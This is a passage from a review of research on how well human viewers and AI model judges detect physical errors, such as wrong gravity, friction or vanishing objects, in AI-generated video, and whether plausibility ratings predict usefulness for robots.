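For example, let *h* be 0.6, *q* 0.8 and *n* 0.2. Someone who always includes the cannonball (*s* = 1) gives the correct answer for the single event, 56%. If people include it half the time, the average answer falls to 38%. The combined question mentions the cannonball, so everyone includes it and answers *hq*, or 48%, which makes the combination seem more likely than the single event.

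Bass and colleagues tested their formula on another 60 people, using 15 scenes with different starting positions and cannonball paths. The formula fitted the answers very well with only *s* adjusted to the data. It also predicts where the mistake should shrink or disappear, such as when the cannonball is heading for a near miss.

This is good evidence that people leave objects out, but weaker evidence that they simulate the rest. The researchers took *h*, *q* and *n* from participants' own estimates, and the formula works the same way however people arrived at those estimates, so someone who used rules of thumb and forgot the cannonball would make the same mistake.

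Partial simulation may not explain every failure. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people routinely lose track of which object is which and, when predicting what will happen, often reverse the order of important events. If raters also lose track of objects, they could fail to notice that two similar cups in a clip swap places behind a robot's arm.

### Why people can catch a ball they misjudge

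Many people believe that heavy objects fall faster, yet the timing of their catches barely changes with the ball's weight. Smith, Battaglia and Vul found a similar gap with pendulums. People drew the wrong path for a weight released from a pendulum, but their responses fitted the correct physics when they had to catch the weight or release it to hit a target.

*Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, the altered-gravity study of a ball rolling off a slope, compared action and judgment on the same trials. After leaving the slope, the ball passed through a box, and participants tried to hit it as it emerged. The researchers set gravity separately for the slope and the fall. The timing errors below are averages and the percentages are medians.

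| Gravity on the slope | Gravity during the fall | Trials called natural | Timing of the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 83.3% | 14 ms early (not reliably different from zero) |
| Half | Half | 66.7% | 89 ms early |
| Double | Double | 26.8% | 47 ms late |
| Normal | Half | 58.3% | 85 ms early |
| Normal | Double | 41.7% | 59 ms late |

People timed their swings well only when gravity was normal throughout. The researchers calculated that if the ball had always fallen normally after leaving the slope, the average error of the same swings would have been 17 ms or less in all five versions. So people swung as if the ball would fall at 9.8 m/s², even after watching it roll under different gravity. Seeing the fall inside the box made no reliable difference.

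This suggests why people who catch well can still be poor judges of motion in a clip. They need only assume normal gravity to catch a real ball, and that assumption always holds on Earth. Judging a clip requires them to notice when the motion on screen departs from that assumption, and people are poor at seeing differences in acceleration.

The version with half gravity throughout caused the largest timing error, but people called it natural more often than any other altered version. If the medians are treated as ordinary rates, Youden's *J* (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) is only about 17 percentage points for half gravity, compared with about 57 for double gravity. Half gravity is close to the average error that Upadhyay and colleagues measured in Cosmos 2.5. The middle half of individual results spanned 74 percentage points, so a small panel's verdict on this error could depend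 heavily on who was in it.

Some researchers instead attribute the gap to separate brain systems for guiding movement and for making conscious judgments. Others, including Ceccarelli and colleagues, blame poor displays. In their furnished virtual room, people judged rolling balls fairly well without having to hit anything, which supports this explanation.

Poor displays are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Vicovaro and colleagues still found large effects of apparent weight with realistic, life-size balls. The altered-gravity study can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of acting, because every participant saw a furnished room and tried to hit the ball. Participants were also more likely to call the motion natural when they had timed their swing well, even after the researchers accounted for gravity. Some may have been judging their own success as well as the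 ball, which people who only watch a video can't do.

### What the theories predict for video raters

Simulation and rules of thumb often lead to the same rating, but they differ for some clips that a world model could easily produce:

| Clip | If raters simulate the scene | If raters use rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| A barely balanced stack correctly stays up | They mark it down because most similar stacks would fall | Their rating depends on a visible feature, such as the stack's height |
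| A collision loses momentum | They object more as the loss grows | They accept it if the lighter ball leaves faster and the heavier one doesn't bounce back |
| A collision appears small or blurred | They tolerate larger errors and rely more on their expectations | Their rating changes little as long as they can see the relevant feature |

The collision that loses momentum would be a particularly useful test. Suppose a wooden ball rolls at 2 m/s into a stationary wooden ball that is clearly smaller and a quarter as heavy. In the generated clip, the heavy ball continues at 0.4 m/s and the light one leaves at 2.4 m/s. Half of the momentum has vanished, which no amount of bounciness could explain. But the clip satisfies both of Gilden and Proffitt's rules, because the light ball is faster and the heavy one has not bounced back. Raters who simulate the collision should object if they can see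 the speeds well enough, while raters who use only those rules should not.

Michotte's experiments on collisions offer some support for the prediction about small or blurred clips. Viewers 1.5 metres from the display saw one object launch another, but from six or seven metres away they saw the first object pass the second without touching it. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people expect objects to miss each other more often than they collide, and rely on this expectation when they can't see clearly. Raters watching a clip in a small window might therefore overlook a faulty collision because they don't see a collision.

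If people simulate only part of a scene, the wording of a question should also affect which errors they notice. Suppose a robot's arm should knock over a cup, but in the generated clip the cup stays upright and a spoon beside it behaves normally. Raters asked whether the spoon moves correctly may leave the arm out of their simulation and approve the clip. They should be more likely to notice the error if asked whether the arm affects the cup correctly, because they would have to simulate both.

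## How well viewers spot physical errors in generated video

Errors in generated video are unplanned, and one clip often contains several, so it is hard to know how many a viewer has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by rendering a scene in a game engine and breaking one physical rule on purpose. People detect some of these planted errors almost every time.

### Impossible events in rendered scenes

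In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta rendered 1,416 clips, each about ten seconds long. Half break one of four rules: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and cannot pass through one another.

The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or has a brick obstacle on it, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is plausible only if the path is clear, and changing course only if there is something to hit, so a viewer can't judge a clip from the ball's motion alone.

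Participants first watched ten correct clips to get used to the rendering. They then rated clips from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each clip, and the majority decided the answer. The majority judged 96.4% of the clips correctly in the main set and 92.4% in a harder set with moving cameras and distracting objects, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Rule tested (main set) | Correct, fixed camera | Correct, moving camera |
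|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist out of sight | 100% | 99.3% |
| Objects keep their shape | 97.1% | 90.4% |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| Objects cannot pass through one another | 96.2% | 95.2% |

People made the most mistakes about shape when the camera moved. This may be because a moving camera can turn away from an object and back again, so the viewer has to remember what the object looked like.

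A single rater is probably less accurate than a majority of three. If each rater is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A majority accuracy of 96.4% then implies that each rater is right about 89% of the time, and an accuracy of 92.4% implies about 83%. If people tend to misjudge the same clips, a single rater's accuracy would be closer to the majority's.

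The test uses a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, 7-month-olds looked longer when a ball sped up while rolling uphill or slowed down while rolling downhill, but 5-month-olds did not.

All nine adults who rated the same ball clips called the wrong motions unnatural. Viewers don't need to estimate a speed or an angle to see that a ball shouldn't speed up as it goes uphill or roll through a wall. Bordes and colleagues did not test errors of degree, such as a ball that falls at half its proper acceleration, so their high accuracy figures don't apply to such errors.

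### Untrained viewers and five video generators

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people spot the faults that video generators produce on their own. They used real clips, some showing physical processes in third person and others showing people working in kitchens in first person. They gave the first frame and a caption of each clip to five generators (Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.5, Sora 2, Veo 3.1 Fast and Wan 2.2), and each generated a continuation.

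The 16 untrained viewers then judged a mix of real clips and generated clips with clear faults. To remove other clues, the researchers cut the sound and the first 20 frames from every clip. They also never showed a viewer both the real and the generated version of a scene.

*J* is the share of real clips that viewers called realistic minus the share of faulty clips they called realistic. Across generators, it ranged from 24.9 to 37.1 percentage points for third-person clips and from 48.4 to 61.8 points for first-person clips.

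Kling 2.5 had the lowest third-person *J*, 24.9 points. This means that if viewers called 90% of the real clips realistic, they also called 65.1% of Kling's faulty clips realistic, and if they approved only 80% of the real clips, they approved 55.1% of the faulty ones. Viewers were told to approve a clip unless they saw a clear fault, so they probably approved most of the real ones. In that case, they also approved more than half of Kling's faulty third-person clips, even though the researchers had already judged the faults to be clear.

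With equal numbers of real and faulty clips, accuracy is ½ + *J*/2. Viewers were therefore right about 62% of the time with Kling's third-person clips, and about 81% of the time with first-person clips from the generator whose faults were easiest to see. The estimate of 89% for a single rater in the IntPhys 2 test corresponds to a *J* of about 77 points.

The researchers had screened the clips for visible faults, so *J* does not account for errors that nobody sees. Adding clips with such errors would almost certainly lower *J*.

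With stricter instructions, raters might have caught more of the visible faults. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), for example, instructs annotators to judge clips by real-world standards and make no allowance for generators' limitations. But strict raters also raise more false alarms, so *J* might not have gone up.

A bigger problem is that viewers saw no generated clips without faults. A viewer who called a clip unrealistic because it looked artificial would have raised *J* without detecting any physical error. The instructions discouraged this, but measuring how often it happened would require fault-free generated clips.

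The 12,000 judgments came from a small number of people. If they were spread evenly, each value of *J* is based on about 1,200 judgments, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points without accounting for differences between viewers. Gaps of a few points between generators therefore mean little. Veo 3.1 Fast had a third-person *J* of 35.5, so its faults were probably easier to see than Kling's.

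### Why some faults are easier to see

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why viewers did better with first-person clips. Generators have seen less first-person footage in training, and the camera moves more, which makes the scene harder to generate. Both reasons imply that the faults were more obvious, not that the viewers were more perceptive. The IntPhys 2 results support this interpretation, since people did slightly worse in that test when the camera moved.

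The number of faults explains little of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran an expert study, in which annotators found an average of 1.28 faults per third-person clip and 1.56 per first-person clip. Among clips with at least one fault, the averages were about 1.5 and 1.7.

*J* also varied with the type of physics. In third-person clips, viewers generally did better with rigid objects and solids that change shape than with light or heat. In first-person clips, they did best with bending, breaking and soft objects, and worse with heat, friction, liquids and loose grains. Zhang and colleagues think people do better when an error visibly changes an object's shape or movement. If a pan heats up too quickly, for example, there may be very little to see.

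Viewers found it easier to tell real from faulty clips when the action was fast. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort third-person scenes into three speed levels, and *J* rose with speed for every generator they compared. They concluded that fast scenes are harder to generate. But people may also be better at seeing fast errors, as Harrison and colleagues found when they changed the length of an animated arm. Either would raise *J*, so the increase alone doesn't show whether fast scenes are harder to generate or their errors are easier to see.

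### What trained annotators found

The untrained viewers gave one answer for each clip as a whole. To learn what had gone wrong, Zhang and colleagues used their 90 trained annotators. Two annotators reviewed each clip, and a senior annotator, one of the 38 best performers, settled disagreements. Annotators described each fault and scored its severity from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (clearly implausible).

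| Generator | Third-person clips with a fault | First-person clips with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| All five | 83.3% | 93.5% |

These percentages measure how common faults are, while *J* measures how easily untrained viewers see them. Nearly all of Kling's first-person clips had a fault, yet Kling had the lowest first-person *J* of the five generators. A developer who relied on untrained viewers would think better of Kling than the annotators did.

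The annotators sorted faults into seven main categories, with an eighth for anything else:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Object permanence | An object appears, vanishes, duplicates or turns into something else |
| Temporal coherence | An object's texture or fine detail changes abruptly between frames |
| Material or state | A material behaves wrongly, such as a liquid that acts like a solid |
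| Contact | Objects hover, or fail to respond when something touches them |
| Cause and effect | An effect comes before its cause, or has no cause |
| Force and motion | An object violates gravity, inertia or momentum |
| Geometry and collision | Objects pass through each other or take impossible shapes |

Temporal coherence faults were among the most common in both third-person and first-person clips. Material faults were also common in third-person clips, and object permanence faults were also common in first-person clips. Some faults were blatant, such as a drawer closing by itself or an object breaking before the bullet reached it.

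Many temporal coherence faults have little to do with mechanics. A clip counts as faulty if the pattern on a shirt flickers, even if the shirt moves correctly. The 83% and 94% figures are therefore not estimates of how often generators get motion wrong.

Force and motion errors, the category that would include weak gravity, were not among the most common faults. Annotators probably missed many errors of degree, such as an object falling too slowly, because slow-motion playback helps someone see an object vanish but doesn't show how fast it should fall. Upadhyay and colleagues found that objects in Cosmos 2.5's clips fell at about half the proper acceleration, which suggests that such errors are not rare. This evidence is indirect, since Cosmos 2.5 was not one of the five generators here.

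The annotators' results cover only generated clips, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. People whose job is to find faults will sometimes report one in a correct clip. The senior review should have removed some of these false reports, but measuring how many remained would require mixing in real clips without telling the annotators.

*PhysicalRealismBench*, a test from the AI company Reka, also objects that clips in Zhang and colleagues' dataset contain more than one fault on average, so it is hard to tell which fault a judge responded to. Reka's own clips contain at most one fault each. Multiple faults also affect the viewer study, because the share of faulty clips that people flag can overstate how well they see each fault. For example, someone who notices any single fault 20% of the time would flag 36% of clips with two independent faults.

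Zhang and colleagues conclude that human judgment is still the gold standard for evaluating physical realism. *PhyProbe* (2026) disagrees, arguing from research on intuitive physics that human perception is not a precise or stable measure of physical correctness. Much of this disagreement comes from treating physical realism as one thing, when people are good at spotting some errors, such as a drawer closing by itself, but poor at spotting others, such as a dropped ball accelerating at the wrong rate.

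### AI models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge, an AI model that rates physical plausibility in place of a person. Zhang and colleagues asked ten model judges whether the behaviour in each clip looked realistic. The highest *J* was 19.1 points for third-person clips and 9.8 for first-person clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the faulty third-person clips and 90.1% of the faulty first-person ones.

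The gap between people and models was much larger for first-person clips. Zhang and colleagues tried three frame rates or frame counts with each of two models, and these are the best results:

| Clips | Untrained viewers, *J* | Gemini 3.0 Pro, *J* | GPT-5.2, *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5, third-person | 24.9 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, first-person | 58.5 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

Showing the models more frames did not reliably help. Gemini's *J* for the Kling clips fell from 13.7 at one frame per second to 8.1 at ten. Letting models reason at length before answering changed their scores by about two points at most. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' visual systems miss brief details, which more reasoning could not recover.

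The models' explanations were often wrong too. In one clip, a hydraulic press crushes two basketballs. The human annotators noted that between 2.7 and 5.8 seconds, the balls shattered without springing back. Gemini 3.0 Pro also called the clip unrealistic, but it placed the fault in the first half second and said the balls had turned into flat, paper-thin textures. A developer who checked only the yes/no answer would mark this response correct.

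Some of the models' leniency may come from how they are prompted. In *PhyWorldBench*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that model judges tend to rationalise unrealistic events, perhaps because they learned mostly from real footage. When the researchers told OpenAI's o1 that the clip came from a video generator and might break physical laws, and had it describe the clip before judging it, its agreement with human raters rose from 61.6% to 75.1%. Agreement here is the chance that the model scores a clip people passed above one they failed, so guessing would give 50%.

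Zhang and colleagues did not mention generated video in their question, so their results may understate what the same models could do. Both studies tested only models available by the start of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to newer ones.

### Missing events and frozen scenes

The raters described so far looked for visible errors. Gu and colleagues also had raters check for missing events. They gave 1,050 prompts to each of twelve video generators, which produced 12,600 clips. Annotators had listed the physical events that a correct clip should show for each prompt. Three paid online workers checked each clip against the list, and the majority decided each answer. A clip passed the physics test only if it showed every event listed.

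Pika 2.0 had the highest overall pass rate, with 37.5% on basic physics, such as motion, energy and optics, and 27.4% on scenes that combine several principles, such as human movement. Eleven of the twelve generators did worse on the combined scenes. These pass rates don't measure how well the workers spotted errors, because the test included no real clips for comparison.

Generators had particular trouble with sudden changes. Gu and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of prompts, each pairing an abrupt event, such as a breaking glass, with a gentler version. Clips of the abrupt events passed 22.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the gentler ones. Another 20 pairs compared scenes involving several forces or collisions with simpler scenes. The pass rates were 12% and 18%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

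In one of the failed clips, a glass falls from a table and lands intact. Real glasses sometimes survive a fall, so a viewer asked only whether the clip looks possible might approve it. Viewers using the list are asked whether the glass shatters, so they notice that it doesn't, but a clip can then fail merely because its outcome is less likely than the expected one.

Some generators avoid visible errors by hardly moving anything. Gu and colleagues examined 50 failed clips from each of the twelve generators and counted those that replaced the requested action with a still or nearly still scene. Such clips made up 34% of Pika's failures and 24% of those of Sora Turbo, an earlier version of Sora, but only 4% to 6% for three of the weaker generators. The better generators had fewer distorted objects and broken scenes, so freezing made up a larger share of their remaining failures.

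Plausibility ratings can miss the failure when a generated scene freezes, because staying still is often physically possible. People will object to a ball that hangs in mid-air, but there may be no physical error for them to detect when a robot doesn't reach for a cup.

### Robot clips and newer generators

In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) found this problem in clips of robots. They used four generators to produce 439 clips from starting frames in public robot datasets, including 110 from Cosmos 3 Nano, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. Annotators rated physical plausibility from 1 to 4 and separately recorded whether the robot completed its task.

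In 30 of the tasks, the prompt also stated a property that the starting frame did not show, such as the thickness of a liquid or the weight of an object. On these tasks, a generator called MAGI had the highest average plausibility, 3.10, but it completed only two, and its robot often stayed almost still. Cosmos 3 Nano completed 20 but averaged only 2.07 for plausibility. A developer who chose between them on plausibility alone would pick the model that completed far fewer tasks.

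When a prompt states an object's physical properties, raters may need to know the prompt to spot an error. One prompt specified that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. All four generators produced a plausible pour, but none made the tea behave like a thick liquid. Someone who saw only the clip would have no reason to object, because ordinary tea pours that way.

Milkey and colleagues had annotators rate a clip's plausibility separately from how well it reflected the property stated in its prompt. Of the 119 clips made from prompts that stated a property, 47 looked mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those ignored the property. Many of the 34 were nearly motionless clips from MAGI. Without MAGI, 13 of 26 plausible clips ignored the property. Six of Cosmos 3 Nano's eight plausible clips did so, but eight clips are too few to give a reliable rate.

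Of the 28 clips that did reflect the stated property, 15 looked physically implausible for some other reason. With a single score for overall quality, a developer could not tell whether the generator had failed to follow the prompt or had produced implausible physics.

People have also rated several generators newer than the five that Zhang and colleagues tested. The Decoder's news report *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* describes a test of reasoning and world knowledge in which Seedance 2.0 got higher human ratings than Veo 3.1 Fast, Kling and Wan 2.6. The models tested still made errors with falling dominoes and a claw machine. Because the ratings cover more than physics, they don't show that Seedance makes fewer physical errors.

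In *Dream.exe* (2026), four people rated generated robot clips from 1 to 5 on physical plausibility, robot stability, match to the task and whether they expected the movement to work. Seedance 2.0 had the highest plausibility rating among the general-purpose generators, which also included Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0. Some models built specifically for robots scored well on plausibility but poorly on the task, because the robot moved convincingly but didn't do the prompted task.

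These scores rank the models but don't show how many errors the four raters missed. The researchers also tested whether the generated movements led to success at the task. Across the models, plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with task success (*r* = −0.03).

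## Whether plausible video is physically accurate

A rating records whether a clip looks right to a viewer. Checking whether the motion is physically accurate requires a measure that doesn't depend on raters, such as film of the real event, a physical constant recovered from the motion, or a robot's success at the task. Few studies have collected both. Ratings generally agree with these measures about large differences between generators, but nobody has shown that ratings track quantities such as gravity and friction.

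### Comparing generated clips with film

Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical events for Physics-IQ, the test used in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2026). In one event, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They filmed two takes of each event from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to produce the next five seconds.

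The Physics-IQ score combines four comparisons with the real footage. Three of them measure overlap, the area that moved in both clips divided by the area that moved in either. The first is based only on where something moved, the second on where and when, and the third on where and how much. A video of a ball rolling along the right path at half speed could score well on the first and badly on the second. The fourth comparison is the average difference between pixels. Dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice, so the researchers scaled the score so that two takes of the same real event get 100.

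The best of the eight generators, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, which ruins a frame-by-frame comparison.

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated clip and asked it to pick the generated one. Sora's clips were the hardest to identify, with Gemini choosing correctly 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the eight generators, realism did not correlate significantly with the Physics-IQ score (*r* = −0.46, *p* = 0.249), and the researchers concluded that visual realism does not imply physical understanding.

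The conclusion is probably right, but this is thin evidence for it. With eight generators, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to be statistically significant. Removing Sora also changes the correlation from negative to about +0.2. And the judge was an AI model, and Sora's videos fooled it far more easily than they fooled people.

The people were five PhD students in computer science who were familiar with generated video. They saw two clips of the same event side by side and chose the more physically plausible one. The study used 25 of the events, and the researchers blurred every clip slightly to hide differences in sharpness. When one clip was real, the students chose it in 197 of 200 comparisons, including all 25 against Sora. They then compared generators with each other:

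| Higher-scoring generator | Lower-scoring generator | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given video (29.5) | Sora (10.0) | 19–6 |
| Lumiere, given video (23.0) | Pika 1.0 (13.0) | 16–9 |
| Runway Gen 3 (22.8) | Stable Video Diffusion (14.8) | 22–3 |
| VideoPoet, given one frame (20.3) | Lumiere, given one frame (19.0) | 10–15 |

Motamed and colleagues concluded that human preferences broadly align with Physics-IQ. The higher-scoring generator received 67 of the 100 votes, but only the 19–6 and 22–3 results are clearly better than chance. If the students had guessed at random, a split at least as uneven as 16–9 would occur about 23% of the time.

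Each student also cast a fifth of the votes, so one person who disliked camera cuts could have shifted a result noticeably. Each pair of clips seems to have received only one vote, so there is no way to tell whether two students would have agreed. Five raters are enough to show that people can usually tell a much better generator from a much worse one, but too few to show that people can rank generators of similar accuracy, which a developer needs when comparing two versions of a model.

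### What a generator finds likely

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested which videos a generator assigns a high probability, rather than testing the videos it produces. Many generators learn to predict random noise added to real footage so that they can remove it. Their predictions are usually more accurate when a video resembles their training footage, so a small prediction error suggests that the generator assigns the video a high probability.

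The researchers rendered valid and invalid versions of 12 kinds of event, keeping the appearance the same. In one invalid clip, for example, a ball bounces higher than gravity permits. They then counted how often a generator assigned the invalid clip a likelihood at least as high as the valid one's. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The best of 12 generators, Hunyuan, had an average error rate of 43.6%, and the worst, AnimateDiff, had 60.8%. Error rates varied widely between events. Hunyuan's was 22% for pendulum pairs and 77% for pairs showing cloth waving in the wind.

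People then rated 120 new clips from each generator for physical consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The rankings of the generators by human rating and by error rate had a Kendall's *τ* of 0.44. This statistic is the share of generator pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve generators make 66 pairs, so the rankings agreed on roughly 48 and disagreed on about 18.

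With 12 generators, a *τ* of 0.44 is barely distinguishable from chance. *τ* also varied by event, from −0.09 for a falling droplet to 0.56 for a cube crashing into a pile of spheres. Many of the invalid clips contained obvious errors, such as objects that teleport or pass through the floor. So the agreement probably reflects errors that people easily detect, and it is little evidence that they would notice a fall that is somewhat too slow.

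### Measuring gravity and friction

Upadhyay and colleagues measure error in physical units, which Physics-IQ and LikePhys do not, by recovering physical constants from generated motion. They filmed objects moving at a fixed distance from the camera in front of a checkerboard, so that they could convert screen positions into metres. A tracking program finds the object in each frame of the generated continuation, and the researchers fit a quadratic curve to its position over time. The curve gives the acceleration *a*, which for a falling object should equal *g*.

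For a block sliding down a ramp at an angle *θ*, gravity pulls along the slope with a force *mg* sin *θ* and friction resists with *μmg* cos *θ*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. The acceleration is therefore *a* = *g* sin *θ* − *μg* cos *θ*, and

*μ* = (*g* sin *θ* − *a*) / (*g* cos *θ*).

Applied to the real footage of dropped objects, the method gave an average of 9.78 m/s², almost exactly the correct 9.81. The generated clips were much further off. These are the average accelerations, in m/s², for NVIDIA's Cosmos models:

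| Model | Filmed drops | Filmed throws | Simulated drops | Simulated throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 1 (diffusion version) | 3.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Cosmos 2 (smaller version) | 8.9 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 13.2 |
| Cosmos 2 (larger version) | 8.4 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 12.5 |

Gravity in Cosmos 2.5 is too weak when the model continues filmed scenes and too strong when it continues simulated ones, so a developer can't fix the error by speeding up every clip by the same amount. Upadhyay and colleagues wrote that models perform similarly on filmed and simulated scenes, but these figures don't support that for gravity.

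A model with a good average can also produce bad clips. Gravity in the larger Cosmos 2's clips averaged 9.1 m/s² for filmed throws, with a spread of ±4.2. If that spread is a standard deviation and the values follow a bell curve, about a third of the clips had gravity below 5 or above 13 m/s².

Generators that start from a single image usually did worse. In simulated drops, objects accelerated at 5.8 m/s² in clips from Kling 3.0 and 1.2 m/s² in clips from Runway Gen-4.5. At 1.2 m/s², an object takes 1.3 seconds to fall a metre, compared with 0.45 seconds under Earth's gravity.

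The friction coefficients in simulated scenes were off by an average of 0.22 for Cosmos 2.5, the most accurate model, and 0.44 for Kling 3.0. The measured coefficients were 0.22 for a real plastic ramp and 0.93 for a rubber one. Most generators gave rubber more friction than plastic, but they did worse with a steel ball sinking through a thick liquid. Most were close to chance at ranking the liquids by viscosity, even though honey is about 12 times as viscous as glycerine.

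Upadhyay and colleagues had 50 people rate clips, but the ratings don't show whether viewers notice errors of this size. Ratings of motion quality had a correlation of 0.85 with the overlap between an object's generated and correct positions. Falling under half gravity soon reduces this overlap, because after 0.3 seconds the object has fallen 22 cm instead of 44. But the overlap also drops when an object melts or vanishes, and viewers may have been reacting mostly to errors like those. The researchers did not compare the ratings with the recovered constants. Collecting ratings for the clips they had already measured would be a cheap way to find out whether viewers notice errors in gravity.

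### Properties the clip does not show

The Cosmos models continued clips in which the object was already moving, so their input contained, in principle, enough information to infer gravity or friction. A robot planning its first push of an unfamiliar box doesn't have that information.

Suppose the box leaves the robot's gripper at *v* = 2 m/s and slides across a level floor. Friction slows it with a force *μmg*. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of *μg*, so a heavier box stops in the same place as a lighter one. The stopping distance is

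*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*).

The box stops after 0.68 m with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and after 0.51 m with a coefficient of 0.4. Both clips are physically possible and look right, but a robot that relies on the wrong one will misjudge the box's final position by 17 cm. Cosmos 2.5 has an average error of 0.22 in the friction coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.3 and the model behaves as if it were 0.52, the predicted box stops after 0.39 m, which is 29 cm short.

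Measuring the box's deceleration in the clip would reveal only the friction coefficient that the model had used, not the real floor's. The robot could estimate the real coefficient by giving the box a gentle push first. With a starting speed of 1 m/s, the box would slide 17 cm if the coefficient were 0.3 and 13 cm if it were 0.4. A world model that accepts earlier footage as input could then use footage of the gentle push to predict the harder one.

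Another solution is to state the property in the prompt, but as Milkey and colleagues found, generators often ignore it. These are the full results for their 119 clips with a stated property, such as thick tea, a slippery table or a stretchy object:

| | Followed the property | Ignored the property |
|---|---|---|
| Looked mostly or fully plausible | 13 | 34 |
| Looked implausible | 15 | 57 |

Plausible clips followed the hidden property 28% of the time and implausible clips 21% of the time, so plausibility barely predicted whether a clip got the property right. However, this result depends heavily on the nearly motionless clips from MAGI. Without MAGI, the figures were 50% for plausible clips and about 23% for implausible ones. Ratings were therefore somewhat informative for the other generators, but a developer who accepted every plausible clip from them would still have been wrong about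 half the time.

Some of the clips rated as having "ignored" the property never tested it. If the robot doesn't tip the teapot, the clip can't show whether the tea is thick, and the rating form had no option for this. The research team rated the clips itself and gave each clip only one rating, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

For each prompt that specified a strange property, the researchers also wrote one that matched the picture, with the same starting frame and task. Specifying the strange property lowered average plausibility by only 0.28 points on a four-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.085). This is consistent with generators usually ignoring the strange property, for example by showing tea that behaves normally.

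### Whether plausible clips are useful to robots

A robot choosing between two ways to grip a cup could generate a clip of each, and both might look right even if only one grip would lift the cup. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of robot planning, warns that a predicted future can score highly as video without showing which action will complete the task.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of world models with several measures of usefulness. Seventy people judged clips of a simulated two-armed robot generated by 14 models. Two general-purpose generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, were among the highest rated for physical adherence. But both scored only 0.12 on a measure of how closely the robot arm followed its recorded path, where 1 is a perfect match. CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.48.

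The gap exaggerates how wrong the general-purpose generators were. CtrlWorld receives the robot's movement commands, while Veo and Wan 2.6 work from a written instruction, and an arm can reach a bottle by many paths. The researchers also trained CtrlWorld on footage of the same robot, which they could not do with the two commercial generators. A low score may therefore mean that the arm took a different but physically possible path.

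Clips of similar apparent quality can differ greatly in their value as training data. An AI judge scored two robot models, WoW and TesserAct, almost equally on physical interactions (0.56 and 0.58). Shang and colleagues then trained a robot policy on 25 generated attempts from each model. On a bottle-adjusting task, the policy succeeded 45% of the time after training on WoW's clips but only 1% after training on TesserAct's. It succeeded 2% of the time with no training on the task and 77% after training on real data.

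For policy testing, the researchers trained five policies of varying skill and ran them both in a physics simulator and inside two world models. An AI judge decided from the generated video whether each attempt had succeeded. Success rates in CtrlWorld closely followed those in the simulator, while those in a version of Cosmos 2.5 followed them only weakly. Both world models overstated the policies' success rates. A developer could probably use CtrlWorld to choose the better of two policies, but not to decide whether either one works often enough to release. Plausibility ratings probably wouldn't reveal this bias, because a grasp that should have failed can look natural when it succeeds.

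Shang and colleagues also combined 16 automatic measures of video quality into one score. It had a correlation of 0.83 with human judgments, 0.60 with a model's usefulness as a source of training data, and 0.36 with its success at planning a robot's movements. This suggests that the qualities people rate highly matter less for planning. But the researchers tested only six models as planners, so the 95% confidence interval for the last correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.91.

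*Dream.exe* allows a more direct comparison with human ratings. Its researchers extracted the robot's movements from generated clips and ran them in a simulator. They reported a near-zero correlation between plausibility and task success (*r* = −0.03), using scores from two AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus. They wrote that human evaluation confirmed the pattern, but their published averages for the 11 models and variants tested give a correlation of about 0.64 between the four human raters' plausibility scores and task success.

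The same people also rated whether they expected the movement to work, and those ratings correlate even more strongly with success, at about 0.88. For example, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy had the highest plausibility rating, 4.25 out of 5, but raters gave it 2.17 for whether the movement would work, and it completed only about 10% of its tasks.

With only 11 entries, some of them variants of the same model, these correlations are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the plausibility ratings' correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.89. The correlations also compare whole models, so they don't show whether raters could pick out the individual clips that would succeed.

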